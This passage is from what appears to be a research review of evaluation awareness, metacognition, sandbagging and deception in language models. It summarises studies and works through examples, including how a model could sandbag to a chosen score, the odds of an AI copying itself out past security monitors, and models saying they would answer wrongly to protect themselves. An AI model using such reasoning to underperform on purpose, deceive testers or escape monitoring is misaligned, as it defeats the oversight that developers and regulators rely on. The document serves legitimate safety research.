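| Proposition 2 | Training that improves general reasoning about the world also improves reasoning about oneself | Empirical |
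| Premises | Models already hold some facts about themselves | Empirical, and easy to confirm |
| Theorem 1 | Better reasoning never lowers situational awareness, and a large enough improvement raises it | Follows only if the empirical steps hold and better reasoners lose no earlier conclusions |
| Compound growth | Gains in the three kinds of reasoning multiply each other | Assumed |

The gap is between the first two steps, because Proposition 1 is about rules and Proposition 2 is about what a trained network does. A student who applies a rule perfectly in a logic class may still fail to apply it to a tax form, even though the rule is equally valid there. Sahoo and colleagues defend the transfer by pointing out that a network processes sentences about itself with the same machinery as sentences about metals. That makes transfer likely, but we need experiments to find out how much occurs.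 They also don't count training that only adds facts as a reasoning improvement, which rules out one obvious kind of counterexample by definition.

Theorem 1 is also weaker than it sounds, because it allows awareness to stay the same when reasoning improves and doesn't specify how large an improvement is needed to raise awareness. An experiment in which better reasoning didn't raise awareness would therefore be consistent with the theorem, though it would count against the practical claim that reasoning is the "critical missing ingredient".

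Compound growth has a formula:

change in awareness ∝ (1 + δ_D)(1 + δ_I)(1 + δ_A) − 1

The three δs are the improvements in deduction, induction and abduction. If each improves by 10%, the right-hand side is 1.1³ − 1, or 0.331. If only deduction improves, by 30%, it is 0.300. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that balanced improvements are disproportionately dangerous, but the balanced result here is only about 10% higher, and they offer no data showing that the gains multiply.

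Another objection is that the inference in the example of deduction is easy, and the hard part is knowing what safety evaluations look like. A model without this knowledge can't reach the conclusion however well it reasons, while a model that has seen thousands of evaluations may recognize one immediately, without deducing anything. Better reasoning would then help only when a model has the relevant facts and the answer isn't obvious from the style.

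### Training, size and thinking mode in open models

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open-weight models from seven families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models judged 500 chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues' collection, and 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.760 for GPT-4.1, 0.789 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.819 for people.

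Three comparisons bear on the choice between components:

- **Instruction tuning** of a base model added between 0.05 and 0.17 to AUROC within a family.
- **Size** added about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters.
- **Thinking mode** made no reliable difference. All the changes were smaller than 0.015, and some were negative.

Nayan and colleagues conclude that training matters more than size, which is true for a typical pair of models. But the largest model had 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. At 0.07 per tenfold increase, that difference adds about 0.13, almost as much as the largest gain from tuning.

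The most useful result for judging *The Reasoning Trap* is the comparison of the same Qwen3 networks with thinking on and off. Qwen3-14B scored 0.714 without thinking and 0.701 with it, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.675 without and 0.682 with. In the ability profiles of Zhou and colleagues, models that reason at length were better at picking out relevant information and modeling other minds, which gave some reason to expect thinking to help here too. Either a chat transcript gave these small models too little to reason about, or they reached a verdict before they began to think.

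Several things could explain why instruction tuning helps models recognize tests. Tuning usually teaches a model that it is an AI assistant, which is a form of self-knowledge. It also familiarizes the model with what conversations with users look like. The simplest explanation is that tuning makes a model better at answering questions, including whether a transcript comes from a test.

One way to separate these explanations is to use a probe, a simple classifier that uses a network's internal activity instead of its answers. Nayan and colleagues ran probes on SAD texts, and their results include eleven base models paired with their tuned versions. The average AUROC was 0.72 for both groups, and the tuned model had a higher AUROC than its base model in only four pairs.

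The equal averages suggest that tuning mostly helps models express a distinction they already make, because the probes should have found a stronger signal after tuning if it had taught models something new about tests. The comparison is rough. The probes used SAD texts while the tuning gains came from chat transcripts, and the probe scores come from each network's best layer, which inflates them. The result still weakens the case that tuning works by giving models self-knowledge.

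### How much of detection is format

Test prompts tend to look like benchmark questions, so a model can score well at recognizing tests by spotting the format. To find out how often this happens, Nayan and colleagues used a set of 5,733 prompts by Viliana Devbunova that separates format from purpose. Both the test prompts and the prompts from real use include some that look like benchmark questions and some that are casual. A model that recognizes only the benchmark format will be right about formal test prompts and wrong about formal real ones, so its AUROC should fall to about 0.5.

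| Model | Chat transcripts | Format separated from purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 0.675 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3-4B, no thinking | 0.667 | 0.541 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.644 | 0.491 |

Gemma2-9B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct identified more than 90% of the test prompts that looked like benchmark questions, but almost none of the real prompts in the same format. The highest score, 0.622, came from one of the smallest models, Gemma3-1B-Instruct. That score may be partly luck, since it is the best of 32 results and the model is otherwise weak.

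Wording also made a large difference. When Nayan and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the SAD texts neutrally, 13 of 36 models became significantly less accurate. A person who understood that a text came from a test would presumably still recognize it as test material after a paraphrase.

Probes of the models' internal activity were more robust than the models' answers. When stronger rewrites stated outright that Gemma2-9B-Instruct was in a simulated test, its accuracy on SAD fell from 0.575 to as low as 0.338, but a probe trained on the original texts still separated the two groups almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.98). Probes of ten Gemma models also scored between 0.63 and 0.75 on the prompts that separate format from purpose, clearly better than most models' answers.

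The networks therefore carry some information about purpose that their answers don't reflect. But a probe is a trained classifier, and it may separate texts by topic or vocabulary rather than by purpose. A high probe score shows that the information is available in the network, but it doesn't show that the model understands its situation.

### What changes as models grow

If larger models recognized tests differently, results from small models would be a poor guide to frontier models. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) published the first systematic study of size, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They probed 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness grows with size as a power law, so multiplying size by a given factor always multiplies awareness by the same amount. They hoped that developers could use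 this relationship to forecast the behavior of future models.

The pattern has not held up well. Chaudhary and colleagues tested only one or two sizes in three of their four families, and they excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because Qwen had reportedly seen benchmark data in training. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and found that the peak probe AUROC was 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and then partly recovered. In the Gemma 2 family, the peak AUROC fell steadily from 0.756 to 0.586 as models grew. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorized the SAD texts and found none.

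Different tests can reverse the ranking of models. When Manek asked models directly about SAD texts, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 did best, with 77% correct, while the 27-billion-parameter version was close to chance at 51%. On the chat transcripts of Nayan and colleagues, models with 2 billion parameters or fewer were close to chance, and the tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was among the best. The two studies may have used different versions of these models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

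As models grow, the cues they use may change more consistently than their scores. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their decisions. Another model then sorted the explanations into categories. Below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the stated reasons concerned format or artificial-looking details, such as invented website names. Around 12 billion, these made up about 60%, and about 35% were memories of particular benchmarks or reasoning about the prompt's purpose.

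A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to the decisions of two Phi-3 models. In the smaller model, the most influential 5% of words and word fragments accounted for about 70% of the signal, compared with 45% in the larger one. This fits the idea that larger models use more of the context, but it doesn't show that they reason about it, because a model can also recognize a pattern spread over a whole page.

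### Whether the measures agree

Nayan and colleagues calculated six measures for each model, including detection in chat transcripts, detection on format-controlled prompts (which separate format from purpose), and the probe score. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures had a statistically significant correlation. Detection in chat transcripts correlated at −0.18 with detection on the format-controlled prompts and at −0.11 with the probe score. By comparison, the typical correlation between ordinary capability benchmarks in the factor studies ranged from 0.56 to 0.82.

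A component can't predict "evaluation awareness" in general if the measures of it don't agree. Reasoning, for example, might predict one measure but not another. Part of the disagreement may be noise, though. With about 34 models, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.34 to be significant, so the study would often miss weak relationships. Few models did much better than chance on the format-controlled prompts, so those scores reflect little real skill that another measure could correlate with.

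The exception is a strong correlation of −0.79 between the ability to detect tests in chat transcripts and susceptibility to framing, so models that were better at recognizing tests tended to change their behavior less. To measure susceptibility, the researchers gave 35 models 200 harmful requests and varied the text around them. Telling models that the situation was real lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 12.2%, and telling them that a grader would assess the answer lowered it to 13.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

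This negative correlation may seem backwards, since the usual worry is that a model will behave differently once it recognizes a test. Model size doesn't explain the correlation, which remains at −0.77 after controlling for the number of parameters. The difference between base and tuned models doesn't fully explain it either, since the correlation is −0.74 among tuned models alone.

The quality of a model's training could still explain this correlation. A carefully trained model may both answer questions about transcripts well and refuse harmful requests however they are phrased. A model that already refuses nearly everything also can't comply much less when told that the situation is real, so it would look resistant to framing simply because it rarely complies. The 37 models are also not independent, since they include the same Qwen3 networks with thinking on and off. Nayan and colleagues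 controlled for size but not for a general capability score, which would have been more informative.

One experiment provides more direct evidence of causation by altering the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along the direction that separates tests from real use. Pushing it toward "test" raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing it toward "real use" lowered the rate by the same amount. A random push of the same strength had a much smaller effect. In this one model, the distinction between tests and real use affects safety, but a model that behaves well only when observed would show the opposite effect.

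### Which ability the evidence favors

For small open models that judge chat transcripts, the evidence clearly favors pattern recognition. Thinking mode doesn't improve their skill, which mostly disappears when testers separate format from purpose. Li and colleagues' finding about writing style suggests that pattern recognition also contributes in frontier models.

Reasoning could still matter more in frontier models because they are much better at the task, and the shift in cues that Singh and Chaudhary observed may continue beyond 14 billion parameters. Their developers also use far more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Li and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI's o3, during training meant only to improve its capabilities, began to reason about how its answers would be graded. They also cite Anthropic's report that the share of tests in which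 Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. That rise may overstate the change in the model's ability to recognize tests, because it partly reflects a change in the model's tendency to mention them.

Task type may matter even more than model size. A chat transcript offers few clues beyond its style, whereas an agent can read files, notice that a server has no other users and compare what it finds with what it was told. Needham and colleagues found a higher AUROC for agentic transcripts, which is consistent with this, although such transcripts may simply contain more obvious signs of a test. Google DeepMind's challenges are probably the best place to look for an effect of reasoning, because a model has to work out what its situation allows and then act on it, for example by editing a configuration file, and recognizing the style of a benchmark doesn't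 help with that.

Self-knowledge has the least evidence behind it so far, but it has also been tested the least rigorously. Tuned models are better at recognizing tests, though they may just be better at answering when asked whether something is a test. Models can barely tell conversations with their own model family from conversations with others. No experiment has varied how much a model knows about itself while keeping its other abilities the same.

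It is also unknown whether any of the three predicts test recognition better than general capability does. Comparing scores across the judges in *EvalDetectBench* would not settle this, because 12 models are too few. If reasoning had a partial correlation of 0.5 with detection, controlling for general capability, the 95% interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.85. Turning thinking on and off in frontier models, on agentic tasks that separate format from purpose, would test reasoning more directly and need far fewer models.

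## Metacognition: how it is measured and whether it tracks risk

Self-knowledge is the least tested explanation of how models recognize tests, partly because researchers who study language models use "metacognition" for at least four abilities that may not occur together. For example, a student can know which exam questions she will probably get wrong but be unable to explain how she solves the others.

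| Ability | What the model has to do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | Estimate its chance of being right | Expected calibration error, and AUROC for ranking |
| Predicting its own answers | Work out what it would answer | How often it avoids an earlier answer that it can't see |
| Reporting internal states | Notice a change that researchers make to its internal activity | Detection rate compared with the false alarm rate |
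| Controlling its own effort or method | Decide whether and how to attempt a task | Earnings compared with those of a model that knows its limits perfectly |

The forum typology's claim that deception requires metacognition doesn't specify which of these is required. Sandbagging is a clearer reason to look at the first, because a model aiming for a particular low score has to know roughly how well it would otherwise do.

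### Calibrated confidence

In August 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open problems in geometric analysis and gave each a probability of at least 50% that it could solve it. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, excluded 13 problems that turned out to be solved already or badly stated. The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 of the other 87, but it solved 9.

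To calculate expected calibration error, researchers group forecasts into bands and, for each band, find the gap between the average forecast and the share of successes.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
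| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

They then average the gaps, giving larger bands more weight:

(42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87 ≈ 0.51

This is a very poor result, since a perfectly calibrated model would score 0. But the AUROC was 0.71, so the model usually gave higher forecasts to problems it solved than to those it failed. Dividing every forecast by six would cut the calibration error to about 0.06 and leave the AUROC unchanged. Someone outside the model can therefore correct overconfidence fairly easily, but would struggle to correct a poor ranking. The measured overconfidence is probably too high, because the model picked the problems and would tend to pick ones it had overrated.

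Other frontier models are overconfident too, though not equally. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers 90–100% confidence, while Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Two models got better Brier scores than the human tester. Calibration generally improved with model size and reasoning effort, but newer models weren't always better calibrated.

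*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models' ratings of how much effort a task would take predicted their success better than their stated confidence did. A model could therefore look more or less metacognitive depending on what testers ask it to rate.

### Knowledge of oneself or of the question

A model can give sensible confidence scores without knowing anything about itself, by judging how hard a question looks. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested for this by asking 20 frontier models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

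The researchers then looked at questions where one model was confident and another wasn't. If confidence reflects self-knowledge, the confident model should do better on those questions, but it rarely did after accounting for differences in overall accuracy. Claude's judgments of itself matched Gemini's performance about as well as Claude's own. The researchers found that mathematics appeared to be an exception because reasoning models were trying to solve the problems when asked about their confidence.

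This weakens the case for metacognition as a separate predictor of danger. If confidence is mostly a sense of difficulty that models share, differences between their calibration scores may largely reflect their accuracy, which a general capability score already includes, and their tendency to answer yes when asked about their own success. But a yes-or-no question may miss finer self-knowledge. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier that used the text of a model's reasoning predicted success better than the model's own verdict did.

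*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) measures metacognition through models' choices rather than their stated confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or delegates it to a teammate whose record it has been shown. A model with good metacognition should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman correlated each model's choices with whether it had answered correctly in an earlier test, controlling for visible cues to difficulty such as subject and length. Many models did better than chance, but the highest partial correlation across 17 models and four question sets was only 0.3.

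The models also relied on misleading cues. Several passed on more of the questions that asked for a number, even though they were better than average at those. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the only model whose team ever scored higher than its better member would have alone.

Training can improve confidence estimates considerably, but perhaps only on material similar to the training data. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between predicted and true accuracy rose from 0.04 for confidence stated in words to 0.73 for a trained probe.

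On questions unlike the training data, however, the probes mostly tracked how consistently a model would choose the same option. This works well when a model's consistent answers are correct, but confidence also stays high when the model reliably chooses the same wrong answer, and users most need a warning about those errors.

### Predicting its own answers

Ackerman's other experiment, the Second Chance Game, shows a model a question it has answered before but hides its earlier answer. The prompt says that answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To comply reliably, the model has to work out what it answered before.

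Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the prompt said that the first response had been lost. Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers in that version and 56% when it learns they were wrong. Its score is the rise divided by the largest possible rise:

(0.56 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.45

A model that predicted its own answers perfectly would score 1, and the best models scored about 0.5. Some of them might have succeeded by choosing implausible options or answering more randomly, but these strategies couldn't explain the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini on either of the two question sets that allowed the check. A different set of models did well in the Delegate Game, so a single metacognition score would combine at least two abilities.

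### Reporting internal states

A model's description of its own thinking may imitate human descriptions in its training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests such reports with concept injection, which adds a known concept to the model's internal activity. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activity while it read text in capital letters, subtracted its activity for ordinary text, and added the difference to its activity during an unrelated conversation. When asked whether it noticed an injected thought, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported one that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

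The speed matters because the model hadn't yet written anything it could have inferred the answer from. But Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded only about 20% of the time, even with the best settings. Lindsey counts a report as genuine only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state, and doesn't come from the model reading its own output. The model must also have registered the state as its own before describing it, which the experiments don't show directly.

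Another experiment tested an ability closer to what a deceiver would need. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the reply, the model said it had meant the word. Some models can therefore refer back to a trace of their earlier intentions, which might help them keep a lie consistent.

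*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied the same ability in open-weight models. Before post-training, Google's Gemma3-27B reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. After post-training, it gave no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of injections at one strength. Weakening its tendency to refuse requests raised detection to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. A low introspection score can therefore reflect a trained reluctance to claim thoughts, which makes even this ability hard to measure separately from the model's tendencies.

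### Acting on self-knowledge

A model's confidence matters little in practice unless it affects what the model does. zxsimon, who also entered the metacognition track of DeepMind's 2026 contest, suggests measuring confidence through bets. If a correct answer earns $1 and a wrong one costs $3, a model that maximizes its expected earnings should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Varying the stakes shows how much confidence the model's choices imply. No winners or scores from the metacognition track appear to be public, so the track adds no evidence on how models compare.

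Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered a model nine programming tasks, one after another, and let it accept or decline each. The model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could do half of them. A model that predicted its own successes perfectly would therefore average $0.50 per offer, and one that accepted every offer would average zero.

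GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior after failures and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the offers and earned more, mainly because it became more cautious, not because it got better at telling which tasks it could do. All the models made roughly rational choices given their own estimates, so the main problem was that the estimates were bad. The models were also risk-averse, so a simple betting test would make them look less confident than they were.

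When Barkan and colleagues asked models to re-estimate their chance of success after every step of a software repair, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Reasoning models did no better than the others, contrary to what the researchers expected. On single programming tasks, more capable models predicted their own success better only within the Claude family.

### Six directions in a model's activity

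Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, looked for metacognition inside models. They wrote pairs of prompts with the same question but different introductions, then trained probes to tell the two versions apart from a model's internal activity. The pairs covered six dimensions:

- **Evaluation awareness:** the answer will be scored, or a friend is asking casually
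- **Self-assessed capability:** the model is an expert, or is small and often makes mistakes
- **Perceived risk:** errors have consequences, or nothing is at stake
- **Computational effort:** answer at once, or take time and show the reasoning
- **Audience expertise:** explain to a researcher, or to a five-year-old
- **Intentionality:** give a precise answer, or explore the topic creatively

The probes' average accuracy rose from 63% in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to almost 100% in those with 30 and 235 billion. The probes also used directions in the models' activity that were nearly unrelated to one another. Li, Bai and colleagues conclude that models have separate metacognitive states, including evaluation awareness.

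That conclusion goes too far, because a probe could succeed just by detecting which introduction was in the prompt. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the effort probe was already perfect at the first layer, before the network had done much processing. The probes also worked on a new set of factual questions, which the researchers take as evidence against shortcuts, but those questions came with the same introductions. Unrelated directions are weak evidence too, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly unrelated. And when the prompt says that the answer will be scored, the model doesn't need to recognize a test on its own.

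The steering experiments are more informative. Pushing the 14-billion-parameter model's activity toward "expert" raised its accuracy on school arithmetic from 25% to 44%, although 25% is an oddly low starting point and part of the gain may come from fixing some other problem. In the 30-billion-parameter model, pushing along the effort direction shortened answers by 28% and raised accuracy from 81% to 88%. Both directions clearly affect how the models work. The audience direction was easy to detect, but steering it alone had little effect. Pushing toward "evaluation" made two of the models less formal, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

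The steering experiments measured accuracy, length and style. Their main limitation for predicting danger is that they didn't test whether steering along any direction changed how often a model deceives or sandbags.

### Why a target score requires self-knowledge

Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions but wants to score 40 so that it stays below a regulatory threshold. It believes it can solve 90. If it can't see the whole test in advance, it might try its best on a random 40/90 of the questions, or 44%, and fail the rest on purpose. Its score will then be

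60 × 40/90 ≈ 27

This score is far below the target and might alert the testers. If the model had correctly predicted that it could solve 60, it would have tried on two-thirds of the questions and scored about 40.

In this example, the model needs only its overall success rate, which it could learn from a published benchmark result without introspection. To make its failures look natural, with errors concentrated on hard questions, it needs to identify which questions it can solve. A model that can solve every question needs neither piece of information, because it has no real failures to allow for.

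In a companion post from July 2025, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, Barkan and colleagues applied this reasoning to real confidence data. They calculated how models would score if they sandbagged based on their stated confidence, though no model actually sandbagged. If the models had aimed for GPT-4.1's score on a programming benchmark, overconfidence would have put all of them below Llama Scout, the weakest in the study. With a target of 70% of each model's true score, newer Claude models would have come closer to the target than older ones, but the GPT and Llama families showed no trend.

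Cruder sandbagging, which aims for a low score but no particular one, requires much less metacognition because a model can answer at random or always choose the same letter. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favored certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. Consistently avoiding correct answers would push a score below chance, but a model has to know the answers to do it.

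A model can also sandbag by reflex. Researchers can train a model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contains a password, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that this may teach the behavior without any understanding of the strategy. Sandbagging therefore does not strictly require metacognition, though a model would probably need it to hit a chosen score on an unfamiliar test without looking suspicious.

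Models that intend to answer wrongly don't always do so. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote they would answer wrongly to protect themselves, then submitted the correct answer. This looks like a failure of control, but the experiment didn't measure metacognition separately, so it can't show whether better metacognition would have helped the models carry out their plan.

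### How much is measurement

No published study seems to have compared metacognition scores with actual rates of sandbagging or deception across models, or to have changed a model's metacognition and then measured either behavior. The claimed link to sandbagging rests on a sound calculation and on simulations that use real confidence data, while the claimed link to deception rests only on argument. Lindsey raises the possibility that introspection helps models deceive or scheme, but calls it speculative.

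The companion post also gives the clearest reason to think that self-knowledge could add something to a general capability score. It models an AI that meets a series of weaknesses in its security and tries to copy itself out when it is confident enough. If monitors catch every failed attempt, its chance of escaping before they catch it is

*fT* / (*fT* + (1 − *f*)*F*)

Here *f* is the share of weaknesses the model can exploit, *T* is the share of those it tries, and *F* is the share of the others it tries by mistake. If *f* is 0.1, a model that tries everything escapes 10% of the time. One that tries 60% of the weaknesses it can exploit and 30% of the rest escapes 18% of the time, though it is no better at hacking. In the simulation, many of the 15 real models were about twice as likely to escape as a model choosing at random. However, the researchers used ordinary programming tasks in place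 of security weaknesses, and newer models did no better once the researchers held baseline ability fixed.

Researchers can now test whether better self-knowledge makes a model behave more dangerously. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a small trained adjustment that raised detection of injected thoughts by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. Researchers could apply it to a model and check whether the model then sandbags more accurately or lies more often. This would be a cleaner test than weakening refusals, which could change a model's readiness to misbehave as well as its self-knowledge.

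### The case for better metacognition

Steyvers and Peters (2025) argue in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that more sensitive and better calibrated metacognition would help make AI systems more trustworthy. A doctor could check the diagnoses a model was unsure of, and a developer could ask a model why it chose an odd plan. Lindsey also expects that models would be more transparent to users if they could report accurately on their reasoning.

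Part of this benefit is measurable even with today's poor calibration. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model solved 4 of the 17 problems (24%) to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with limited computing time would do well to start with the 17.

Better calibration could make an honest model easier to check, but it would also remove a safeguard against dishonest ones. Overconfidence makes sandbagging models miss their targets in the simulations, so better calibration could make them harder to catch. The evidence for the benefits comes from models with no apparent reason to mislead. A model with accurate self-knowledge could still misreport it, so auditors would need to compare its reports with something they control, as Lindsey did by injecting thoughts into the model.

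## Deception: the ability and the tendency

A model could identify exactly what it can do and still report it honestly. Deception requires the tendency to deceive as well as the ability, and researchers mostly measure the two in separate experiments. The results also depend on how deception is defined, because some benchmarks count honest mistakes as deception.

### Error, hallucination and role-play

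*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception by the false beliefs it produces, much as Bengio and colleagues do, and ranks it by how goal-directed it is. For example, a model might tell a user that there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model may have no good information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have seen mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may choose the claim to serve an objective of keeping the user engaged.

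The same sentence can be a plausible guess, a learned agreement, or a claim that serves an objective. Shi and colleagues call the first two "behavioral" deception and the third "strategic" deception. To call a case strategic, they want evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and chose the output for that reason.

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses a narrower definition that excludes hallucination, the invention of content without a basis in fact or source material. Under this definition, the victim's false belief must differ from what the system itself holds true, and it must lead the victim to do something that benefits or could benefit the system.

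The narrow definition of deception is better for predicting danger. Models invent fewer facts as they learn more, but they may not tell fewer strategic lies. A benchmark that counted both together could show no change even as strategic lies became more common.

Suppose a model reports that a software deployment succeeded when it failed. The four cases then look like this:

| Case | The model's answer to a neutral question | Whether the audience takes the report at face value |
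|---|---|---|
| Error | "It succeeded", because the model misread the log | Yes |
| Hallucination | Changes from one attempt to the next | Yes |
| Role-play | "It failed" | No, because the report is a line in a play |
| Deception | "It failed" | Yes |

Testers can check the middle column by asking the model again without pressure. The last column is harder to check because nearly every test of deception uses a made-up scenario, and the model may treat it as fiction.

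Shi and colleagues also divide deception into fabrication, omission, and pragmatic distortion, which means misleading people with true statements. All 50 benchmarks they surveyed test fabrication, but only nine test omission and only three touch on pragmatic distortion. Any component that predicts deception on these benchmarks therefore mostly predicts false statements. Theory of mind plausibly matters more for pragmatic distortion, because the deceiver has to foresee what the listener will infer.

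### Perceiving, planning and performing

Chen and colleagues argue that deception emerges when training gives a model an incentive to deceive, the model has the necessary capabilities, and something such as weak supervision triggers it. They divide the capabilities into perceiving, planning and performing, and support this list mostly with arguments and individual examples.

| Ability | How it could help a deceiver | Evidence that it tracks deception across models |
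|---|---|---|
| *Perceiving:* self-knowledge | Hiding weaknesses | Only simulations of sandbagging |
| World model | Predicting which lie will work | Indirect: models trained with more computing power know more facts and also lie more under pressure |
| Theory of mind | Working out what the victim believes | No direct comparison |
| Situational awareness | Noticing when somebody is watching | Weak: telling models that they were under evaluation barely changed what they did |
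| *Planning:* long-term planning | Keeping a false story consistent | No direct comparison |
| Strategic reasoning | Choosing between tactics | A reported correlation with skill at writing coherent deceptive answers |
| Goal-directedness | Persisting when honesty gets in the way | Giving a model a goal has a large effect, but nobody has compared models by how goal-directed they are |
| *Performing:* persuasion | Making the lie believable | Larger models do better in deception games, which also reward other skills |
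| Tool use | Altering logs or files | No direct comparison |

Some developers already test for prerequisites of scheming. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues measured two kinds of reasoning that they believe scheming requires. A failure on these tests is more informative than a pass, as with any test of a necessary ability.

Theory of mind has the strongest argument behind it. Psychologists argued in 1983 that anyone who sets out to create a false belief must understand that other people can have false beliefs, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The argument is convincing for planned deception, but it doesn't show that models with more theory of mind deceive more.

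Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, followed a series of open-weight models and found that reading comprehension improved while theory of mind did not keep pace. Because theory-of-mind scores don't simply rise with general ability, they could improve a prediction based on general ability alone. But theory of mind barely improved, so it is a poor explanation for any deceptive skill that did improve.

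The other problem is that theory-of-mind tests may not measure a separate ability. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internal workings of Qwen2.5-14B as it solved false-belief puzzles, and ran some checks in a Gemma model. They found a group of attention heads (small units that move information between words) that track whether a representation still matches the world. The same pattern appeared for out-of-date photographs, which involve no other mind, and for tasks without natural language. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out additional processing specific to beliefs, but a high score on these puzzles may partly reflect a general skill at noticing mismatches.

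### How well models deceive

Early experiments found that deceptive skill rose with capability. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 could carry out deception strategies, while an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. The difference could have come from size, memorized examples or training on human feedback. In the murder game Hoodwinked, killers controlled by GPT-4 avoided being caught more often than killers controlled by smaller models. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) summarizes OpenDeception, a test of 11 models in which larger models had particularly high rates of both deceptive intention and success.

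Games of this kind test deception along with every other skill a player needs. A killer may escape because it lies well or because the other players forget who was where. *WOLF* (2025), a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, partly addresses this by labeling each statement as deceptive or not. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) criticizes earlier versions of such games for making players speak in turn, which prevents free debate.

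Persuasion tests have a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that Claude 3 Opus wrote arguments as convincing as those written by people, but a convincing argument can also be true.

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell truthful personal stories from deceptive ones, with an AUROC of 0.86. They then compared how people and Meta's Llama 3.3 rewrote stories to fool it. Both had up to ten attempts, saw the classifier's verdict after each one, and had to preserve the story's meaning.

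| Task | Success, people | Success, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie pass as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story pass as a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Someone who understands what makes a story sound false should be able to make it sound either more true or more false. People did this by removing signs of real experience when they wanted a story to sound invented and adding them when they wanted it to sound true. Llama made much the same changes whatever the goal, and those changes happened to make stories sound true.

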